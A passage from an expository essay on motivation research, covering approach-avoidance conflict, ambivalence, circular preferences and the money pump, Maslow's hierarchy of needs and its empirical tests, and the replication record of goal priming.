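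Chen, Reutter and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Automatic Behavioral Tendencies in Approach-Avoidance Conflict Decisions*, tried to make the two motives equal in advance. They asked each of 75 people how many cents they would pay to avoid a shock, and used each answer, 14 cents on average, as that person's reward for accepting one. On average, people's behaviour towards a shape that signalled both money and shock fell between their behaviour towards shapes that signalled only one of them, but individuals differed widely, with some mostly approaching and others mostly avoiding. The researchers had presumably not found everyone's true point of indifference, since what people say they would pay to avoid a shock may differ from what they would want in return for accepting one.

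Virtual reality lets researchers create conflicts closer to those of everyday life. In *Navigating the approach-avoidance matrix*, 242 people had to collect enough energy to survive while moving between water, a forest and a desert. These places differed in their rewards and in the risk of an electric shock. People favoured the safest place even though it offered the least energy. Their stated motives agreed with their choices, but a standard questionnaire about sensitivity to reward and threat did not predict their behaviour.

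### Measurements that change from month to month

Many psychologists use a simpler task to measure a person's automatic tendency to approach or avoid something. They show her a picture of a spider, for example, and time how quickly she pulls a joystick or phone towards herself and how quickly she pushes it away. Early studies linked these tendencies to phobias, drinking and smoking, but later ones often failed to find these links.

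In *Test-retest reliability of a smartphone-based approach-avoidance task* (Zech, Gable and colleagues, 2022), 1,077 people did an approach-avoidance task on their phones with happy and sad faces and with disgusting and neutral scenes. Of these, 248 repeated it monthly until they had done it eight times. A single session poorly predicted how a person would compare with others in another month, with reliability below 0.3 for both sets of pictures, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging all eight sessions raised it to 0.73 for the faces but only 0.5 for the disgusting scenes. Reliability had averaged 0.15 in four earlier studies.

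Such low reliability can hide a real correlation. Zech and colleagues calculate that if attraction to food truly correlated at 0.40 with body mass index, a task with a reliability of 0.20 would show a correlation of only 0.18. The problem mostly affects studies that compare individuals. Boyd and Enisman compared types of conflict, and an average difference between conditions can be sound even if the task ranks individuals poorly.

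The two halves of a single session correlated much more strongly, at 0.85 for faces and 0.72 for disgusting scenes. So the task may measure something that is stable for a few minutes but changes by the following month. If so, people's impulses fluctuate, though their terminal goals may stay the same.

### Positive and negative at the same time

In social psychology, "ambivalence" means evaluating the same thing both positively and negatively. An ordinary rating scale from bad to good can't detect it, because someone with strong mixed feelings and someone who doesn't care may both choose the middle. In 1972 Kalman Kaplan solved this problem by asking people to rate a thing's good qualities while ignoring the bad ones, and then the reverse.

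Researchers can combine the two ratings into a measure of potential ambivalence, meaning how far a person's evaluations conflict whether or not she notices. One widely used formula, from Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin (1995), is

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

where P is the positive rating and N is the negative one. It gives a high score when both ratings are strong and similar. Suppose the nurse rates the good side of a promotion at 6 out of 7 and the bad side at 5. Her score is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. A colleague who doesn't care about promotion and gives both sides a 1 scores 1, and another who rates the good side at 6 and the bad side at 1 scores 3.5 − 5 = −1.5.

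Felt ambivalence is how torn a person says she is. It usually has a correlation of only about 0.4 with the ambivalence calculated from her separate positive and negative ratings, partly because people don't always have both sides in mind. Ian Newby-Clark and others found in 2002 that the two measures agree better when both evaluations come to mind quickly and about equally fast. People can also feel torn for reasons the calculation leaves out. Joseph Priester and Richard Petty found that students felt more ambivalent about an issue when they disagreed with their parents about it.

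Mixed feelings are often comfortable until someone has to act on them. In 2009 Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues gave people either balanced or one-sided information about an issue and measured how well their skin conducted electricity, which increases with arousal. People with balanced information were more aroused when they had to commit to one side. The researchers argue that having to choose makes people think about what might go wrong and how much they would regret it. People may then postpone the decision, leave it to someone else, or look for arguments that favour one side. The nurse could have mixed feelings about promotion for years and become tense only when the application form arrived.

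Ambivalence research shows that people can evaluate the good and bad sides of something separately. They can still compare the two on a common scale, just as a shopkeeper who records income and costs separately can still calculate profit.

### Does wavering need more than a utility function?

The place where Miller's rat stops is easy to represent with a utility function. At distance d, approach exceeds avoidance by (60 − 0.25d) − (100 − 1.25d) = d − 40. If we treat this difference as the gain from moving one centimetre closer, and add up the gains along the alley, the utility of each position is

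U(d) = −½(d − 40)²

The curve has a single peak at 40 cm. Extra hunger moves the peak to 20 cm. If the stronger tendency acts alone, the peak is sharper but stays in the same place. An observer who knew only where a rat stopped couldn't tell whether it was torn between food and fear or simply liked that spot.

The utility function also leaves out how intense the conflict is. If we add 20 to both approach and avoidance, the function is unchanged and the lines still cross at 40 cm, but both tendencies at that point are now 70 instead of 50. A pounding heart or a strong pull against a harness could reveal the difference. This omission doesn't mean that the rat lacks a consistent ordering.

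Explaining delay requires an account of how someone reaches a decision, but not a second scale of value. Suppose a person compares two options through a series of passing impressions, each favouring one or the other, and decides when one option is ahead by ten impressions. If 70% of her impressions favour the better option, she will need about 25 impressions on average. If the options are equally good and each impression is equally likely to favour either, she will need an average of 100. She will also change her mind more often, which could explain why the students' mouse paths were most roundabout when the offer was close to their point of indifference.

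Choices between bad options take longer than choices between good ones, which is harder to explain. The difference between gaining 10 and gaining 11 is the same as the difference between losing 10 and losing 11, so this model predicts the same delay. People may take longer over bad options because they discount later outcomes. If they discount by 10% per moment, putting off a gain of 10 for one moment reduces its value to 9, while putting off a loss of 10 improves it to −9. An experimenter could remove this advantage by making the outcome arrive at a fixed time, however quickly the person chose. If people still took longer over the bad options, discounting would not be the explanation.

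Even a good reason to wait doesn't explain why Enisman's participants kept moving back to the midpoint, since they could have waited without moving. Lewin's forces do explain it, because each option's influence changes as the person approaches it. Modellers still use such gradients. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* (2026), for instance, uses approach–avoidance theory to infer people's motives from how they move. A utility function could represent the same movements if being near a bad option were unpleasant in itself, but it would then describe how people feel while choosing as well as what they want from the choice.

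Nearness would be a more serious problem for the hierarchy claim if it reversed someone's preference between the same two outcomes. Miller's theory, which he extended to nearness in time, implies that a patient could prefer to have a tooth out when the appointment is a month away but prefer to keep it when she reaches the dentist's door. Wavering at the door would not by itself show such a reversal, but a researcher could test for one by asking her for a binding decision at both times. If her answer changed although she had learned nothing new about the tooth or the operation, no fixed ranking of the two outcomes would fit both decisions.

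## Circular preferences and heterarchy

Decision theorists call a person's preferences intransitive if the person prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. No common scale or utility function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

### McCulloch's six neurons

In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked what kind of nervous system would produce circular preferences. He pictured each purposeful activity as a closed circuit with an end of its own, which the animal doesn't value as a means to anything else. To choose between two activities, the animal needs a connection through which one circuit inhibits the other.

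If an animal prefers end A to B and C, and B to C, we can draw the circuits on flat paper as three rings, one inside another, with each ring inhibiting those within it. McCulloch calls this a hierarchy of values. If the animal instead prefers C to A, the innermost ring also needs a connection to the outermost one, which has to cross the ring between them. On the surface of a doughnut, the connection can be drawn without crossing anything. Six neurons are enough to build this net. An animal with it has no highest good, because whichever of the three ends we pick, it prefers another.

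McCulloch called this arrangement a heterarchy. Arbib points out in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the word's dictionary meaning was "the rule of an alien". Researchers in cybernetics adopted it for structures that look like hierarchies but aren't strictly ordered.

McCulloch showed that a simple and orderly nervous system could have circular preferences, but not that any animal has them. His evidence that animals do was a single sentence mentioning reports from experimental aesthetics, economics and research on conditioned reflexes, without citing an experiment. He concluded that "for values, there can be no common scale", but this goes too far even if the reports were right. A person whose preferences among three paintings are circular may still rank her health, her job and her family consistently. She may even have a highest good, if she prefers some fourth thing to all the paintings.

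### A circle made from orderly parts

Circular preferences can arise from perfectly ordinary rankings. Suppose the nurse is choosing between three flats and gives each one marks out of ten.

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Low cost | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Status | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats. She ranks them A, B, C for comfort; B, C, A for cost; and C, A, B for status. If she compares two at a time and takes the one that is better on more counts, she will choose A over B for comfort and status, B over C for comfort and cost, and C over A for cost and status. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in majority voting, where three voters with these rankings would produce the same circle.

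The nurse's rule goes wrong because it ignores how much better one flat is than another. B is far cheaper than A and only slightly worse in other ways, but the rule counts this as two to one for A. If she added up the marks instead, B would get 20, A 15 and C 13, and a ranking by totals can't be circular.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May argued that many real preferences are like this. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent, the second the most beautiful, and the third the richest, and their rankings on these qualities formed the same pattern as the nurse's. Seventeen students chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. According to May, they had picked whoever was better in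 two of the three qualities.

They might have used a simpler method, thinking of one quality at random for each pair and choosing whoever was better in it. Each student would then have had a two-thirds chance of making each choice in May's circle, and so an 8/27 chance of making all three. About 18 of the 62 students would have produced the circle, which is very close to what May found, even if none had used the majority rule. Each student also chose only once between each pair, so May couldn't tell a lasting circle from a passing one. In a later study of choices between partners, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, individuals rarely made circular choices.

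### Small differences that add up

Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles from a set of five, labeled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore this small difference between neighboring gambles and take the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when comparing a with e.

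He tried this on 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weeks, each chose from every pair 20 times. One student chose a over b 15 times, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose a over e only three times. Six of the eight made circular choices of this general kind.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. After similar screening, choices were circular in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% Tversky would have expected from consistent preferences and chance variation.

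None of the students in the second experiment had noticed that their choices were circular. One said he must have made a mistake, but he called the rule that would produce such choices reasonable when Tversky explained it to him. The rule often is reasonable, as when an employer who knows that test scores are unreliable ignores a three-point gap and hires the more experienced applicant. But several such gaps can add up to a difference large enough to matter.

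Tversky wanted to know whether he could reliably produce circular choices, so he picked people who were likely to make them. His results don't show how common such choices are.

### Circular or just changeable?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most apparent circles come from preferences that change but are consistent at any one time. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She prefers the alumni center to the library two thirds of the time, the library to the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop to the alumni center two thirds of the time. This is because she teaches near a different one of the three on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and always picks the closer place. Her rankings on the three days match the nurse's rankings for comfort, cost and status.

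Their test for a real circle works because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a circle. If someone always has some consistent ranking, however often it changes, the proportions for the three choices can't add up to more than 2. They add up to exactly 2 for the adviser, and would add up to 3 for someone who always followed a fixed circle. Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time and e over a 85% of the time. The total of 2.15 is above the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair the excess could easily be chance.

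Only one of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limits by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across people and found significant violations in four, no more than chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 people they had not screened, adding two other sets of gambles. One person violated the limits significantly, in two of the three sets.

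These results suggest that stable circles are uncommon, even among gambles designed to produce them, but they are weaker evidence for a common scale. The adviser has such a scale, since she always wants the shorter walk and only her location changes. But Tversky's students saw the same gambles every week. If their rankings changed from one choice to the next, they were consistent at each moment but had no lasting order of preference. A defender of the hierarchy claim would have to say that each person had a fixed order and sometimes misjudged the gambles.

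The test can also miss circular preferences. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that someone could pass even if their preferences were circular in one direction a third of the time, circular in the other direction a third of the time, and consistent the rest of the time. Someone with perfectly consistent preferences could fail if they made mistakes more often on some pairs than on others.

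Birnbaum therefore asked 22 people each question twice in each of 30 sessions, and treated a change of answer within a session as a mistake. In one set of gambles, X had a 2/3 chance of paying 15 and a 1/3 chance of paying 3, Y always paid 10, and Z had a 1/3 chance of paying 27 and a 2/3 chance of paying 5. X will probably pay more than Y, Y will probably pay more than Z, and Z will probably pay more than X (with a chance of 5/9), so anyone who always picks the likelier winner will have circular preferences. Seven people showed significant signs of circular preferences at least some of the time, in one direction or the other, and 14 showed signs that their preferences had changed between sessions. The questions came from a design meant to produce circular preferences. *Dominance and transitivity*, a 2023 study by Birnbaum with 220 people, found that only about 3% of preferences were circular.

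### Quick choices and whole options

People generally choose more slowly, and make more mistakes, when two options seem almost equally good. So if circular choices were mistakes, at least one choice in each circle would tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) based a test on this in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, counting x as truly preferred to y only if, for every time limit they applied, people had chosen x within the limit at least as often as y.

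Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 people. It determined every preference in about 21% of the possible circles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these, an average of 19% and 14% were in fact circular. Typically, a person gave up a little money for better odds several times, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which brought her back to where she started. The researchers argue that neither mistakes nor changes of ranking can explain these cases. Their argument depends on quick choices reflecting strong preferences. But each person answered the same question 48 times in the first experiment and 20 times in the second, so people might also have been quick because they remembered their last answer.

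Tversky's theory suggests that people can have circular preferences when they compare options feature by feature, unless they weigh differences in a consistent way, but not when they judge each option as a whole and then compare the totals. In *holistic versus analytical processing preference transitivity*, people chose more consistently between products when they thought about three people who would like each product than when they thought about three of its features. Thinking about their reasons for buying a product also made their choices more consistent than thinking about ways to use it. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) also reports some circular preferences and links consistency to considering one option at a time. If this is right, the same person may have a common scale when she thinks about what she wants a flat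 for, but not when she goes down a list of features.

Circular choices are rare in some other recent work. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people made none within any group of budgets. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) found that most inconsistencies in households' choices were direct contradictions, in which a household takes one basket of goods when it could have had another, and later does the opposite. On average, only 7.7% of the inconsistencies depended on a longer circle. Direct contradictions also count against a single fixed ordering, so looking only for longer circles would miss most of the evidence.

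### The money pump

A popular argument against circular preferences is that they would lose people money. Suppose the nurse will pay $10 to swap any flat for one she prefers, and starts in flat C. She pays to move to B, pays again to move to A, and pays a third time to move back to C. She is now $30 poorer and willing to repeat the cycle. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) mentions the further suggestion that markets may drive out people with such preferences.

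The argument gives the nurse a reason not to have circular preferences, but people have plenty of traits that cost them money. It would be evidence that people lack such preferences only if these losses tended to remove them. For the nurse to lose money this way, someone would have to offer her the right swaps in order, and she would have to care enough to pay each time and keep going without noticing. This might happen to a careless trader, but it is unlikely to happen to someone choosing a career or a spouse. Tversky's students made hundreds of choices and remained almost certain that they were consistent, but nobody charged them for their inconsistencies. Even if the nurse did notice, she could stop swapping and still prefer each flat to the next.

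Paying for a series of changes that ends where it began also doesn't prove that someone's preferences are circular. The adviser might pay a small fee each day to move her meeting and get a shorter walk each time.

### Loops of means

The nurse's circle of preferences is not a loop of means, because she doesn't want flat A in order to get flat B. She would have a loop of means if she wanted to be healthy so that she could work, and wanted to work so that she could pay for what keeps her healthy. This loop, like eating to work and working to eat, disappears when we give each goal a date, because good health in March lets her work in April, and April's wages pay for the dentist in May.

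Dating the goals doesn't explain why she wants any of them. Suppose she wanted health only for the sake of work, and work only for the sake of health. Her last month of good health would lead to no more work, so it would be worth nothing to her. The work she did to secure that month would then be pointless, as would the health that made that work possible, and so on back to today. As the regress argument implies, she must want something in the series for itself, such as feeling well or seeing her patients recover.

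Attaching dates to preferences can also remove a circle, as it did for the adviser. But if the nurse preferred A to B on Monday, B to C on Wednesday and C to A on Friday, and nothing about the flats or her circumstances had changed, we would have to say that her ranking had changed. Her preferences would then be consistent but not stable. Attaching dates to health and work doesn't imply any such change, because she can want the same things all year.

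Goals that last for years are harder to place in a sequence. Suppose a woman stays in a choir to see her friends, and keeps up with those friends so that she will go on enjoying the choir. We can split this loop into separate events, where a rehearsal leads to a drink with her friends and the drink makes her look forward to the next rehearsal. But if she thinks of the choir and the friendships as wholes that cover the same ten years, the loop remains. To find out what she wants, we could see what she does if the choir closes or her friends move away. If she keeps up whichever is left, she wants it at least partly for some other reason. If she would give up either one without the other, she may want the combination for its own sake.

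## Studies of needs and their order of priority

In *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), the American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that some human needs usually come before others. He put physiological needs such as food first, then safety, love, esteem and self-actualization, by which he meant the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming.

Maslow called the order of priority among needs an order of prepotency. In his account, someone who lacks everything will want food most, and will dream about it and forget about poetry, history and new shoes. Once he regularly has enough to eat, he starts to care about safety, and when he is safe he starts to care about love. Maslow thought that a satisfied need stops motivating people altogether.

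Maslow thought that a need could appear before the previous one was fully satisfied. He illustrated this with made-up figures for an average citizen, who might have satisfied 85% of his physiological needs, 70% of his safety needs, 50% of his love needs, 40% of his esteem needs and 10% of his need for self-actualization. He also wrote that "most behavior is multi-motivated". For example, people eat for comfort as well as to fill their stomachs, and in theory a single act could express all five needs.

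The familiar pyramid shows Maslow's needs as separate levels, but Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?* notes that it is hard to find evidence that he ever drew one. *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?* (Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard, 2019) traces the drawing to management textbooks.

Maslow allowed for many exceptions to his order of needs. Some creative people keep creating when their basic needs are unmet. After long unemployment, a person may be content for life with enough food, and people who had no love as infants may lose the need for it. People who have never gone hungry tend to underrate food, so a man may give up his job to keep his self-respect, then want the job back after starving for six months. Martyrs give up everything for an ideal, and Maslow suggested that they can do so because their needs were well met in childhood. He added that his order describes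 what people want, and that they may not act on those wants.

These exceptions make the order hard to test. If a hungry man gives away his bread, Maslow can say he wanted the bread more but didn't act on that desire. Maslow also thought people who are used to hunger bear it better, so a martyr's endurance could come from either a comfortable past or a deprived one. He based the theory mostly on his clinical experience and presented it as a programme for future research.

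### Coming first and being a means

One need can take priority over another without being a means to it. The nurse doesn't eat lunch to have friends, and she would still get hungry if a friendship ended. Priorities can also change from day to day while the goal graph stays the same. On Monday she has missed lunch and wants food more than company, but on Tuesday, after a large dinner, she wants company more.

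Maslow's theory contains both an order of priority and a hierarchy of means and ends. The order of priority ranks the basic needs, which he called "apparently the only ends in themselves". He treated everyday desires as means of satisfying these needs, and thought that a desire matters more the more directly it serves one. Wanting an ice cream cone is trivial if the person only wants to cool her mouth, but important if it is an indirect way of seeking love.

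Maslow also used means and ends to explain the most common exception to his order, people who seem to put self-esteem before love. He thought many of them act confidently because they believe people love the strong. If so, they seek esteem as a means to love, and love still comes first. Researchers could test this by seeing whether such people stop caring about esteem once they feel loved, but Maslow offered no evidence that they do.

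In the 1950s, Harry Harlow separated the need for contact from the need for food. Many behaviourists thought that babies want their mother's company only because they have learned to associate her with food. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) describes how Harlow raised rhesus monkeys in isolation with two artificial mothers, one soft and one made of wire. The monkeys preferred the soft one even when they got all their food from the wire one, so their liking for contact didn't derive from food. They weren't starving, so the experiment doesn't show which need would have come first if they had been.

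### A strict order allows no trade-offs

The strictest kind of priority is a lexicographic order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of the first letter, whatever the later letters are. If f is how well an option satisfies the need for food and s is how well it satisfies the need for friendship, then

(f, s) is better than (f′, s′) if f > f′, or if f = f′ and s > s′

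Suppose one way of life scores 80 for food and 10 for friendship, and another scores 79 for food and 100 for friendship. Someone who puts food strictly before friendship takes the first, and would still take it if the second offered a million times as much friendship, because friendship counts only when the food scores are equal. Similarly, if safety came strictly before love, nobody would cross a busy road to visit a friend when staying at home was even slightly safer.

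A lexicographic order is consistent and can't be circular, so it satisfies the common-scale part of the hierarchy claim. But it has no rate at which a person would exchange food for friendship. If food (f) and friendship (s) are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, the utility function U = 101f + s gives the right ranking, because one extra point of food outweighs all the friendship on offer. If the scores can be any real number in that range, no utility function works. Each level of food would need its own interval of utilities, from no friendship to full friendship, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more possible levels of food than there are fractions.

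A hungry person can put food first without ranking her needs in a strict order. Suppose the day's first meal is worth 100 to the nurse, the second 40 and the third 10, while an evening with a friend is always worth 30. She will choose the first and second meals over the evening, but the evening over the third meal, though her ends and her utility function stay the same all day. She would also skip the first meal for anything worth more than 100, which she would never do if food strictly came first.

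Neal Miller's rats stopped partway to food because they feared a shock, so they seem to have traded off food against safety. If food had come strictly first, they would have gone all the way to it however strong the shock, and they would have stayed away however hungry they were if safety had come first.

### What hunger does to other motives

In the best-known study of extreme hunger in people, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave 36 healthy men about half their usual food for 24 weeks in 1945. The men lost about a quarter of their weight. They thought and talked constantly about food, some collected cookbooks, and many lost interest in sex and other people's company.

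The men closely resembled Maslow's hungry man in that hunger dominated their thoughts for months, but most of them still chose to keep to the diet. They were conscientious objectors who had volunteered to help doctors treat starving civilians after the war. They were also weak and tired, which may partly explain their loss of interest in other people.

In mice, researchers can produce hunger without starvation by switching on the brain cells that drive appetite. Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) used this method alongside food deprivation in *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition*. Hunger suppressed thirst, fear and interest in other mice, but often only when the mice could get at food. That counts against Maslow's idea that an unmet need pushes the others aside whatever the circumstances. It doesn't rule out a strict order of choice, because when no food is available, all options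 are equally bad for hunger, and even a mouse that always puts hunger first would choose according to its next need. To test for a strict order, an experimenter would have to vary the amount of food and the danger, and see whether a large enough danger outweighs a small enough meal.

Maslow warned against drawing general conclusions from starvation. He wrote that chronic hunger tends to hide the other motives of an animal or a person, and that few people in a peaceful society ever experience such hunger.

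### Questionnaires about needs

Most tests of Maslow's theory have used questionnaires with people who had enough to eat. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed them in 1976 and found at most partial support for his order of needs. Their review covered ten studies that used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together from person to person, and three in which people ranked their needs. The studies they reviewed that followed people over time did not support the idea that satisfying one need makes the next more important.

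The ten factor analyses are weak evidence for or against Maslow's order. Replication Index's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* (2023) objects that factor analysis relies on differences between people, whereas Maslow's order is supposed to hold for everyone. Suppose three people rate the importance of food at 9, 8 and 7, and friendship at 3, 2 and 1. The two sets of ratings are perfectly correlated. If the friendship ratings were 1, 2 and 3 instead, the correlation would be perfectly negative, yet all three people would still put food first. The studies that followed people over time are a more serious problem for Maslow, because he made a claim about what happens when a person's needs are met.

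A later questionnaire study, *Maslow and the motivation hierarchy*, reports results that support Maslow. The more fully people had satisfied one need, the more fully they tended to have satisfied the next one up. But a good income could produce the same pattern by paying for food, a safe neighbourhood and time with friends. People with more family support had also satisfied all five needs more fully, which suggests that the satisfaction of some needs has common causes. And the study measured how fully people had satisfied their needs, not how much they wanted to satisfy them further.

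### Needs and well-being in 123 countries

Louis Tay and Ed Diener ran a much larger test in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries to the Gallup World Poll between 2005 and 2010. The questions covered six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. For example, people said whether they had lacked money for food in the past year and whether they had someone to count on in an emergency. They also rated their lives from 0 to 10 and reported their recent positive and negative feelings.

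People whose needs were better met were happier in every region of the world. Food and shelter had the strongest link with how people rated their lives, while social support and respect had the strongest links with positive feelings. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", but that people can have good relationships and self-actualization even if their basic and safety needs are not completely met. Maslow's own account allows for this, since he described the average citizen as having every need partly satisfied.

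Tay and Diener also found that each need's link with well-being was largely independent of whether the other needs were met, which is harder to reconcile with Maslow's theory. This suggests that having friends made about as much difference to the well-being of people without enough food as it did to anyone else's. If friendship mattered only once people had enough food, having friends should have made little difference to the well-being of people who lacked it.

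This is good evidence that several needs contribute separately to well-being, but it doesn't show which need determines what someone does at a given moment. A woman who is short of food may be much happier because she has a friend, yet still spend the whole day looking for food. The poll also asked about the past year, so many of those who had lacked money for food were presumably not hungry when they answered.

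### An evolutionary revision

Kenrick and colleagues argue that Maslow's pyramid mixes up three questions about a motive: what it evolved to do, when it develops in a person's life, and whether it has the person's attention now. The answers can differ. For example, Maslow classed sexual desire with hunger as a physiological need, although sexual desire becomes active only in adolescence.

"Renovating the Pyramid of Needs" removes self-actualization from the pyramid on the grounds that it probably has no evolutionary function of its own. Artists and musicians often gain status and partners by developing their talents, so the paper places self-actualization under the motives for status and mating. The top levels of the new pyramid are finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for children. The levels overlap, since adults who have children still need food and friends. Which motive is active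 depends on the situation. For example, someone at lunch with her boss will forget about food and promotion if a scorpion crawls up her leg, but probably not if an ant does.

Kesebir, Graham and Oishi (2010), in *A Theory of Human Needs Should Be Human-Centered, Not Animal-Centered*, object that this framework leaves out what is unique to humans, above all culture's power to shape what people want. Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues (2010), in *Pyramid Power*, reply that people everywhere share the same fundamental needs but rank them differently depending on their sex, age, culture and circumstances. Schaller and colleagues accept that people seek meaning and wisdom, but deny that these are separate needs, because understanding the world helps people satisfy all their needs.

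That reply settles what belongs in an evolutionary list, but is little help in working out what people want for its own sake. It also weakens the pyramid as an order of priority. Schaller and colleagues still propose a default order, in which immediate physiological needs typically come before others and finding a mate comes before parenting. But finding a mate usually comes first because people need one to have children, so a single parent won't necessarily put dating before their child.

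*Family Matters* (Ko, Pick et al., 2020) used data from 27 societies and found that people generally consider family bonds more important than finding a partner. Even single people and students, who cared more than others about finding a partner, rated caring for relatives as more important. These ratings measure importance, but Maslow's order is about urgency. A mother may care far more about her children than about food and still eat breakfast before she takes them to school, though she might give them her share if there weren't enough for everyone.

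## Studies of how situations activate and combine goals

People act on different goals in different situations. Psychologists say that a cue activates a goal when it brings the goal to mind or makes it influence what someone does. A goal can still be stable if the cue only activates what the person already wanted. It isn't stable if the situation creates it, so that she starts wanting the thing when she arrives and stops when she leaves.

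### Words about winning

In goal-priming experiments, researchers show people words or pictures connected with a goal, usually without saying why, and see whether people then pursue it. John Bargh and colleagues published the best-known example in 2001. Their 78 participants solved a word-search puzzle that contained either words about achievement, such as "win" and "succeed", or neutral words, such as "carpet" and "river". Everyone then did more word searches, and those who had seen the achievement words found more words. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the achievement words had activated an unconscious goal of performing well.

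*Unconscious Motives and Actions* suggests two other possible explanations. The words may have made people feel energetic, so that good search methods occurred to them first, or may have given them an ordinary conscious wish to do well.

The effect may also not exist. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment as closely as they could, although Bargh no longer had most of the original puzzles. Participants drew a folded puzzle from a box so that the experimenter couldn't know which kind they had. Among the 98 people analyzed, those who saw achievement words later found an average of 17.8 words, while the others found 19.4. This difference was opposite to the prediction and not statistically significant. Bargh's group had found a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues tested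 66 people with that delay and again found no effect.

### Averages and replications

Supporters of priming rely mainly on meta-analyses. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 133 studies in which people saw words linked to an action or goal, and found an average effect (d) of 0.35. But after a correction for missing studies, the effect was 0.40 in published studies and only 0.12 in unpublished ones. The studies were also so small that, on average, they seemed to have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effects they tested for.

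*Priming Behavior* (Dai et al., 2023) combined 351 studies, including some that used pictures or ideas such as money and God as primes. Its estimate depends heavily on what one assumes about unpublished studies.

| Method | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished reports only | 0.26 |
| Correcting for larger effects in small studies (two versions) | 0.29 or 0.15 |
| Assuming that researchers often hide results that aren't significant | 0.27 |
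| Assuming that they also hide significant results in the wrong direction | 0.03 |

Dai and colleagues prefer the assumption behind the 0.27 because their collection includes some negative effects. They also report that a small effect remained under the most severe bias they considered when they used a different method, which accounts for studies that contribute several results. But a researcher who expects achievement words to help has little reason to publish a finding that those words hurt, so the last row of the table deserves more weight than they give it.

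Only three of Dai and colleagues' 224 reports described studies registered in advance, and these showed no effect on average. They think three reports are too few to count against priming. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that Dai and colleagues wouldn't dismiss positive results so easily, and that they never work out what effect to expect in a new experiment. By their own figures, the true effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the variation follows a bell curve, nearly one experiment in five has a true effect below zero, even if the average of 0.37 is right.

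Close replications are less open to these biases. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) found 70 of them, covering all kinds of priming, not just goal priming. Of the 18 replications whose team included one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded. None of the other 52 did, and their average effect was 0.002. Chance alone should produce about one success in 52.

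Some defenders reply that priming depends on details of the setting that outsiders fail to reproduce. They may be right, but an effect that sensitive to setting would explain little of what people do outside laboratories. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, a more recent defence, estimates the effect of achievement primes at 0.44, but it still averages experiments of the same general kind. The three it adds to an earlier analysis all measured behaviour within minutes of the prime. Until independent teams can produce the effect reliably, goal priming is poor evidence for or against the hierarchy claim.

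### Waking a goal or creating one

Even if priming worked reliably, it wouldn't necessarily show that goals are unstable, because cues might only activate goals people already have. In that case, a cue should mainly affect people who have the relevant goal, whereas a cue that creates a goal could affect anyone.

The priming studies are uncertain evidence, but they better fit the idea that cues activate dormant goals. Weingarten and colleagues found an effect of 0.44 for goals that mattered to participants and 0.21 for goals that mattered less. They also mention experiments in which cues about drinks affected only thirsty people. Hart and Albarracín (2009) found that achievement words made people with a lasting drive to achieve pursue achievement, but made people who lacked this drive pursue fun, so the words didn't supply a goal of their own. These comparisons need larger samples than a simple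 test of priming does, so they are even less secure than the main effect.

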